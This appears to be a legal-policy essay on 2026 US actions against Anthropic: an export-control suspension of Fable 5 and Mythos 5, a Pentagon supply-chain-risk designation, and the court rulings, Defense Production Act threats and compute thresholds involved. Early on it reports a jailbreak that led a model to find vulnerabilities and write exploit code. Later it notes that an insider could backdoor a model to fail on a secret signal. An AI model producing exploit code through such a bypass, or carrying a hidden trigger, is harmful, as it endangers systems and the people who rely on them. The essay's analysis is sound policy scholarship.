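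Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported such a weakness. They had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official told Axios that the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

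At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in a Bloomberg report, News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not describe the danger. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

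The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing. President Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

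### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Some reporting also suggested that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that this rests on a single source.

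Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would also stop more harmless requests.

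Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to lose. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and Commerce has published nothing that contradicts the results. The tests show that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker nothing new, but they do not rule out that a more skilled attacker could have gone further. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that defeats all its safeguards. The government's worry was reasonable, but as far as outsiders can tell, it had little evidence to justify acting within hours.

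### The letter's legal basis

The Export Administration Regulations control American goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* starts from "all items in the United States" and then lists exclusions. Most of those items can leave the country without a licence, because an exporter needs one only if another rule requires it.

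An "is informed" letter imposes such a demand on one company. BIS sends it privately, and it takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a federal rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. A public rule often follows. The June letter to Anthropic was new in its breadth, covering every foreign national in the world.

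One of the two authorities Lutnick cited is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to ask him whether Commerce had followed the interagency review and public notice process that the section requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of the four was Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act.

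The other is a regulation on military intelligence, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to impose a worldwide licence requirement, which covers even a dentist in Norway. Commerce could answer that a Chinese officer can pose as a Norwegian dentist online. That is true, and would justify checks on users. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign spies some factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

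### The definitions

Suppose two Canadian engineers use Fable 5 through a web page, one working in Toronto and the other in San Francisco on a temporary visa. Commerce's order covered both, but the definitions treat them differently.

The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a Defense Department reproduction, lists blueprints, diagrams, formulae and "models" among the forms that information may take. Mayer Brown dates the word "models" to at least 1996, so its drafters cannot have had chatbots in mind, and the words listed beside it suggest that it refers to design models. An official who relied on it would be making the argument that failed in *McBoyle*, where the literal words also fitted. The definition also raises the question of which item the information is for, and Lutnick did not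 name one.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* first defines an "export" as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. When the Toronto engineer asks Fable 5 a question, a reply crosses the border, but the model stays on the servers.

The engineer in San Francisco is already in the country, so nothing crosses a border. But under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The rule treats an engineer on a temporary work visa as a foreign person, but not citizens, permanent residents or certain protected people, such as refugees.

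A deemed export requires a "release". Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, this happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares technology or source code in speech or writing. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS explained when it revised these definitions in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely potential access to technology. Someone who chats with Fable 5 does not see its weights or code.

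The rule on deemed exports separates source code, which programmers write and can read, from object code, the translated form that a computer runs. Showing source code to a foreign colleague counts as an export, but giving them object code does not. Model weights fit neither label well. Like object code, they can't be read by people, but they are also the valuable part that a rival would want to steal. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to the weights is probably a release of technology. If a court classed them as object code, Anthropic could give them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco without a licence, an absurd result for a national security law.

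The regulations also exclude published information and software. Harvard Law Review describes this as a plausible defense for Anthropic, since it had distributed Fable 5 so widely. That argument looks weak, because the public could use the model but never received a copy. Weights that a company does publish generally fall outside the regulations. This is backwards for a safety law, because published weights can never be recalled, while a company that keeps its weights on its own servers can withdraw the model in an hour but doesn't qualify for the exclusion.

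In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had already taken the view that access to software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, and the opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

### What Anthropic was supposed to have exported

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that Commerce might have been controlling.

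The weights fit the definitions best, since they are the closest thing to a technical item here. But a control on them would not have applied to either Canadian engineer, because neither receives them. It would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, and to anyone abroad the company sent a copy to. On this theory, Anthropic did not have to switch anything off for its customers.

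Export controls could plausibly apply to the model's outputs. If Fable 5 writes information that someone needs to develop or use controlled hacking software, that text may itself be "technology". The Toronto engineer certainly receives it, so there is no dispute about whether anything was released. But Lutnick's letter imposed the licence on the models by name and did not mention outputs. Most of what Fable 5 writes is also harmless, so a ban on all foreign use would depend on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous part, which brings the dispute back to the Amazon report. A rule about outputs would also apply equally to the weaker models that wrote the same exploit code, none of which Commerce restricted.

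Only the claim that access itself is the export matches what happened, because only that claim makes every foreign user's session unlawful without a licence. It is also the weakest legally. The best argument for it is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers it receives. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this, so Commerce could argue that access lets foreigners acquire the technology gradually. Harvard Law Review replies that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule.

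| What the licence covers | Who would need one | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Recipients of a copy abroad, and foreign staff who handle the weights | Does not explain why customers lost access |
| Outputs | Foreign users whose answers contain information needed for a controlled item | Lutnick named no outputs and no controlled item |
| Access | Every foreign user, including those living in the United States | Past opinions on cloud software, and the meaning of "release" |

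Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API lets other companies' software use a model.) If so, Anthropic shut down more than the letter required. Lutnick evidently disagreed, since the second letter lifted the requirement for named partners, which had only ever used the model remotely. Anthropic had 90 minutes to act and faced a threat of prosecution, so it was unlikely to test whether the letter covered remote access.

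Some lawyers defend the order. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if officials believed a jailbreak had given foreigners access to dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. This explains well why a government wants an emergency power, but the argument depends on there having been an export to stop.

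### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued over the letter, though Anthropic did not. The company makes software that lawyers use to draft documents and manage cases, and it depends on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

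Legion argues that Commerce went beyond the 2018 Act and that use of a hosted model is not a release. It also argues that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which an economic sanctions statute protects from control. The first two arguments look strong on the text. The third has an obvious problem, since Lutnick did not invoke the sanctions statute. The 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, so Legion probably has to show that Commerce acted outside its powers, which is harder than showing that it reasoned badly.

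Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in the case has been reported. A judge could dismiss it as moot. Legion's best counterargument is that Lutnick expressly kept the right to impose the requirement again, and courts sometimes continue a case when the defendant could easily resume the conduct. If the case is dismissed, the next developer to receive such a letter will have no more guidance than Anthropic had.

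### The category written for model weights

Export law already had a definition written for frontier models. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and added an entry, 4E091, to the list of controlled items. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It excluded models whose weights were already public, and closed models less powerful than the best of those, because restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download would achieve little. The "E" in the code stands for technology, so the drafters had also settled whether to treat weights as technology or as something more like object code.

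In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS did not formally remove 4E091 until 19 November 2026, although several commentators on the Anthropic order wrote as if the rule had already gone. The regulations therefore still contained a definition of controlled AI models during the June dispute, but the government had promised not to use it, and officials relied on general wording instead.

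Enforcing 4E091 would have had a different outcome. It covered model weights, so it would have helped against theft or against a developer that sent a copy to an unsafe place, but the two Canadian engineers would have kept their access. A definition written for AI can fail to cover a danger just as an old one can, and this one did because its drafters worried more about who possessed a model than about who used it. 4E091 did offer a public test that applied to every developer, so a company could look up whether its model was covered before spending money on a launch.

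Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could have taken a middle course by using 0Y521, a temporary category for items that officials think they should control but have not yet classified. BIS could have described the hacking abilities that concerned it, placed models with those abilities in this category, and published the result. This would have taken longer, but it would also have covered Anthropic's competitors.

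### Remote access since June

In January 2026, before the order, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of items subject to the regulations. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power. The bill is not conclusive evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has. But together with the three advisory opinions, it makes Commerce's position in June hard to defend. The bill was still pending when Lutnick lifted the order.

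If it became law, Commerce could in principle require a licence for the Toronto engineer's use of Fable 5 without stretching the meaning of "export". That would settle the question of authority, but BIS would still have to decide which models are dangerous enough to need a licence and how good a developer's filters must be.

The November rule that removed 4E091 deals with remote access to chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have been able to rent time on them in other countries, and BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop them from avoiding existing limits. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance,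 roughly 2,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, across one data centre or several linked ones. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

The drafting avoids the difficulty that Commerce met in June. BIS attached the condition to the chip's shipment, which is an export on any reading, rather than declaring that renting a chip over the internet is an export of the chip. The condition concerns what the chip will be used for. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. This approach is hard to apply to models, because a frontier model that stays on American servers has no shipment to attach a condition to. Whether a foreigner's chat with an AI model is an export remains as unclear as it was in June.

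### The order as safety oversight

The letter was a better way to stop a model quickly than any safety law in force. California's SB 53, for example, does not let the state stop a release. Commerce acted three days after the release, and Anthropic withdrew the models within hours. If the jailbreak had really given criminals Mythos's abilities, that speed would have mattered a great deal. But the order came after the public had the model, because export law gave nobody a reason to examine it before then. Anthropic had let the government test the safeguards for weeks before the launch, but that arrangement was voluntary.

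The evidence is harder to judge because Commerce has kept it private. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the department. According to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the filters it had treated as inadequate. Officials may have had intelligence that they could not share, but the export definitions did not require them to show anyone, even in confidence, that this model was more dangerous than those they left alone.

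Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an "is informed" letter does not have to, so Commerce can prohibit a company's product with less scrutiny than it needs to approve a single sale. Lutnick did not publish any criteria for lifting the order or reimposing it. Some observers suspected that politics had played a part, because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic and had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to confirm or rule out.

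The company did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The complaint was sound, although companies often praise regulation in general while resisting the specific rules they face. The order's indirect effects may be larger than its direct one. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. On the day of the partial release, OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had given to the government. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path. More testing before release is a gain for safety,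 but it now depends on a threat whose legality no court has confirmed.

The weakest part of the order was its treatment of people by nationality. A jailbreak works for an American criminal as well as for a foreign one, yet if Anthropic had been able to sort its users, the order would have left Americans with full access. It also applied to the company's foreign employees, who could not use Mythos 5 for two weeks. Rozenshtein warns that such controls could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worries the government, and make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit from abroad. The definition of a foreign person suits a blueprint for a missile part, where the fear is that someone will take the knowledge home. Here, it excluded foreign members of a safety team that was repairing a filter, and the British institute that was testing the models lost its access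 for the same reason.

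## Supply-chain and defence-production law applied to an AI developer

Three months before the export order, the Pentagon had applied another security definition to Anthropic. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Defense Department (now calling itself the Department of War), determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a supply chain risk. Two federal statutes let the government exclude a supplier on that ground, mainly to prevent tampering with the technology it buys. The department had found no evidence of tampering, but Anthropic had refused to sign a contract clause. Hegseth used both statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite results.

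### Two definitions of supply chain risk

The older statute is section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) traces it to 2010, when Congress worried that a globalised computer industry exposed the military to counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Defense Department's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

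The newer statute, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to the heads of other agencies. Congress passed the act the year after the government told agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, for fear that the Russian government could use it to spy. Section 4713 keeps most of the 2010 sentence, so the drafters evidently started from it.

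| Part of the definition | Section 3252 (2010) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Named acts | Sabotage; maliciously introducing unwanted function | The same, plus extracting data |
| Catch-all act | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| Stages covered | Design through to maintenance | The same, plus disposition and retirement |
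| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology, and the information on it |
| Effects | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" | Surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" |

Most of the changes have obvious security reasons. A thief can copy data without breaking anything, and a discarded computer may still hold secret files. "Any person" covers a supplier's dishonest employee, who may not be an adversary in the usual sense. The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" mattered most in the litigation. To subvert a system is to undermine it, but "manipulate" can mean either trickery or skilful handling, as when a potter manipulates clay.

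Under both statutes, an official must first find in writing that national security requires the exclusion and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 also requires the official to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent.

### The dispute over Claude

The department had used Claude since 2024 without recording any supply chain concern about it. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to attack targets by itself, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused,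 he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media, adding that no military contractor could do business with the company.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco heard the section 3252 case and set the designation aside on 27 August. She read the definition as aimed at covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. On her reading, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms.

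The government's written case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, dated three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once it is running on the department's systems. The department and its contractors also test each new version before they use it. The government then narrowed its claim, arguing that Anthropic might poison a future version.

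Lin doubted that anyone had really feared this. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and according to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it. The department had also skipped the risk assessment that its own regulations require from its intelligence under secretary, and had not told Congress which milder measures it had considered.

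The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin also held that the measures punished the company for its speech and denied it due process. Those findings don't depend on the definition of "supply chain risk", so the designation would have failed even under a wider reading.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

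The D.C. Circuit majority relied on dictionary meanings. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court. Neither meaning requires a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

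The majority noted that the restrictions Anthropic openly trains into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority also relied on an episode in January, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software.

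Lin had considered similar facts and given them little weight. The refusals the government cited in California happened at a public health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nobody disputed that Amodei had told the department Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", show that Congress meant deliberately subversive acts carried out by deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of limits on its product. She also pointed out that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

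### Why the results differ

| Question | California court, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What conduct counts? | Covert sabotage or hacking | Control over a product that denies the department some use, whatever the motive |
| Does opacity matter? | All large models share it, so it cannot single out one supplier | The department will need new versions, and Anthropic trains them |
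| How much deference? | Even the maximum cannot supply a missing reason to suspect sabotage | "More deference" on assessments of national security |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Were the procedural errors harmless? | No | Yes, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond |

The definitions partly explain why the two courts differed. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which is narrower. But both courts were applying the same First Amendment, and they disagreed about why Hegseth had acted. Lin gave weight to the social media posts, in which Hegseth called Anthropic arrogant and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", while the majority gave weight to the contract negotiations.

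Judicial deference mattered more because section 4713 does not require malice. If it did, the department would have needed evidence of malice. The main questions left are whether exclusion is necessary and whether a milder measure would do, and judges are reluctant to second-guess a defence secretary on either. The same three judges had shown this reluctance in April, when they refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their comparison of a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company with judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. On milder measures, the majority let Hegseth exclude Anthropic entirely because checking every contractor's use of Claude would be slow and uncertain.

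The text gives the majority some support, since Congress replaced both "adversary" and "subvert" in 2018 and "maliciously" qualifies only one item in the list. But the dictionary meanings it relies on cover much ordinary software. A supplier whose program stops working when the licence expires has arranged the program's operation to prevent a use, so it meets the definition as the majority reads it. Whether that supplier keeps its contracts then depends on the judgement of the official whose power the definition was supposed to limit. Frazier (2026) adds in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind do not match the dictionary meanings.

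The stated risk also differs from the reason for the exclusion. The court held that the department acted because Anthropic refused a clause. If Anthropic had signed, the department would presumably have kept using the same Claude with the same training. The best reply is that the refusal was evidence of how the company might train later versions.

### What the rulings do with opacity

Nobody can read a large model's weights and list everything the model will do. Michael's memorandum called Claude "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. That left only its distrust of the company, which Lin held was not enough. The D.C. Circuit answered the related point that Anthropic has no remote kill switch. It reasoned that because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version,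 a guarantee about the delivered version was of limited use to a department that "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI would be "totally different" three months later. This is true, but the department decides when to install a new version and tests it first. The tests may miss a well-hidden flaw, but that risk exists with any supplier.

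A broad definition has some value for AI safety. Somebody inside a developer could train a model to favour a particular person or to fail on a secret signal. If the culprit were domestic, "any person" would cover them, but "adversary" might not. Neither definition clearly covers a model that misbehaves without anyone intending it, since each refers to the acts of an adversary or a person. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping agent as a tool for similar reasons. An agency that caught a model sabotaging its work could still stop using the model, but would have trouble bringing the sabotage under either statute.

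The majority's reading also applies to safety measures, because training a model to refuse certain requests controls its operation so as to deny a use. This covers Anthropic's training against helping with biological weapons, which the department did not object to, as well as any training to refuse surveillance requests. A developer that sells to the Pentagon now has a reason to build in fewer limits, or at least not to argue about them.

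### Appeals and present effect

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

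In the California case, Anthropic (2026) notes in its brief that the government appealed in April against Lin's earlier, temporary order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against the final ruling too.

For now the section 3252 designation has no effect and the section 4713 exclusion stands. According to MeriTalk, the label prevents contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Its practical reach is hard to judge. In the California case, the Justice Department said the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude for other customers, or under a general licence to write software for the military (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note by the law firm Wiley). Those statements concerned section 3252 and do not bind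 the department under section 4713.

### The Defense Production Act and the 2023 reports

Hegseth's other threat rested on a much older law. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the President could steer scarce materials such as steel and copper to the military. Two of its powers matter here:

- Section 101 lets the President require companies to accept defence contracts and to fill them ahead of other customers' orders.
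- Section 705 lets the President demand information needed to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

Both depend on the term "national defense", which Congress has widened over the years. It now includes energy production, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering power to require reports on frontier models. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the weights, how they were protected from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too. The following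 January, the White House announced that it was using the Act to compel developers to report safety test results. In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

Technology trade groups and Republican politicians objected that the Act was meant to secure production for the military, not to supervise private research. They argued that the government was not buying the models, no material was scarce, and Congress had not voted for any oversight of AI. Commerce replied that the armed forces would come to depend on such models, so the government had to know who was building them and whether the models were reliable and secure.

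Commerce's argument fits the words of section 705 fairly well, because Congress wrote them for surveys of industry and left much to the President's discretion. It fits the Act's purpose less well. A shipyard survey is used to find out whether the yard can build enough ships, while the 2023 reports were meant partly to show whether the product was dangerous to the public.

Unlike the older laws in earlier sections, the reports applied to the company that trained the model, came before release, and dealt directly with theft and misuse. But they could not stop a dangerous model, and because the duty to report came from a President's order, the next President could end it.

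### The 2026 threat

Hegseth wanted to use the same Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two restrictions. He would have needed section 101, which gives the government power over contracts. The Pentagon ordinarily uses this section to mark an order as a priority, and the supplier moves that order to the front of the queue. In those cases, both sides already agree on what the product is.

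His power to compel Anthropic would have depended on whether he wanted to change the contract or the model. Anthropic restricted military use only by contract and had no technical means of enforcing those restrictions on the department's systems. An order to drop them would have changed the terms of sale for an existing product, while an order to retrain Claude to refuse nothing would have required a new product, which is a much bigger step for a law about prioritizing contracts.

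Under Commerce's regulations, a company may reject a priority order if the customer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term. The government could have replied that the Defense Production Act allows the President to allocate services on whatever conditions national defence requires. No court has decided the point, because Hegseth used the supply chain statutes instead.

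Another provision of the Act protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying with an order under it. If the President ordered a developer to remove a safeguard under the Act and the model then injured someone, the developer would probably be immune, and the injured person could lose the product liability claim they would otherwise have had.

The government used the same Act to ask developers about their safety tests and, less than three years later, to threaten one that would not drop its limits. Those who criticized the reporting order in 2023 can fairly cite this as the trouble with elastic statutory language. But the later threat did not depend on the earlier use. Section 101 had been available to every President since Truman, and it would still have been available to Hegseth if Biden had been more cautious. The reporting order may have made it seem more normal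 to govern AI through this Act, which makes it harder for the order's defenders to object to the method.

### The government's answer

Officials dispute that they were working against safety, and their first argument is about who has the authority to decide. Hegseth wrote that the President and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives", and that the department wanted Claude only for lawful purposes. On this view, Congress and the courts set the limits on surveillance and weapons, and a supplier that adds its own limits is claiming a veto without having been elected.

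The government also argues that the limits are dangerous. According to Lawfare's summary of its case, undisclosed guardrails that reflect a company's private morality could put soldiers and civilians at risk. A model that refuses an instruction in the middle of an operation, perhaps without warning, could get people killed.

The first point is a strong reason to buy from another vendor but a weaker one for declaring a company a security risk. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its vendor, and Amodei had offered to help move its work to another one. The government says ending its own contract was not enough, because other contractors build Claude into the systems they sell. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already deal with unwanted subcontractors, and that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memorandum.

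Secret guardrails would be a hazard, but the two restrictions in dispute were written into a contract that both sides had read. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly from the same worry about reliability, since he thought Claude might make a fatal mistake if it chose targets on its own. A clause allowing every lawful use does not address that worry, because a model can be bad at a lawful use.

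The promise to stay within the law also protects Americans only as far as the law does, and Congress wrote much of American surveillance law with older techniques in mind, such as the pen register. Amodei argued that AI can assemble far more from data the government may already lawfully hold or buy. If he is right, "lawful" now covers surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind, and in this case the broader meaning favours the government.

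## How well compute thresholds keep track of the frontier

The drafters of frontier AI laws had AI models in mind, so their definitions should last longer than those in export, procurement and hacking law, which fit AI models badly because they were written for other things. The best test of this is the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the definition of a frontier model that American drafters have copied most. In December 2026, just over three years after the threshold first appeared, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below it.

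### From one order to three state laws

When President Biden's executive order introduced the figure in October 2023, no model on the market had reached it, which suited a reporting duty aimed at the next generation of models. By the time President Trump revoked the order, the Biden administration had also put the figure into its export control entry for model weights. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act draft then adopted it. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, finds no strong technical basis for the figure. Later drafters probably chose it mainly because earlier rules had used it.

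The first model known to have crossed the 10^26 threshold was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same month and told Simon Willison that it would not count as a 10^26 model. Willison (2025) reports that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though Anthropic expected future models to be much bigger. So before California passed SB 53, there was already public evidence that a leading developer could compete with a model below the threshold.

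SB 53 nevertheless came to rely more on the compute threshold as it moved through the legislature. To spare smaller startups, legislators first added a $100 million revenue test to the definition of a large developer. They then raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and at the same stage excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

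### Models above the line

Early critics of the threshold mostly argued that it would soon cover too many models. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its estimates for 2030 ranged from 61 in a cautious scenario to 528 in an aggressive one.

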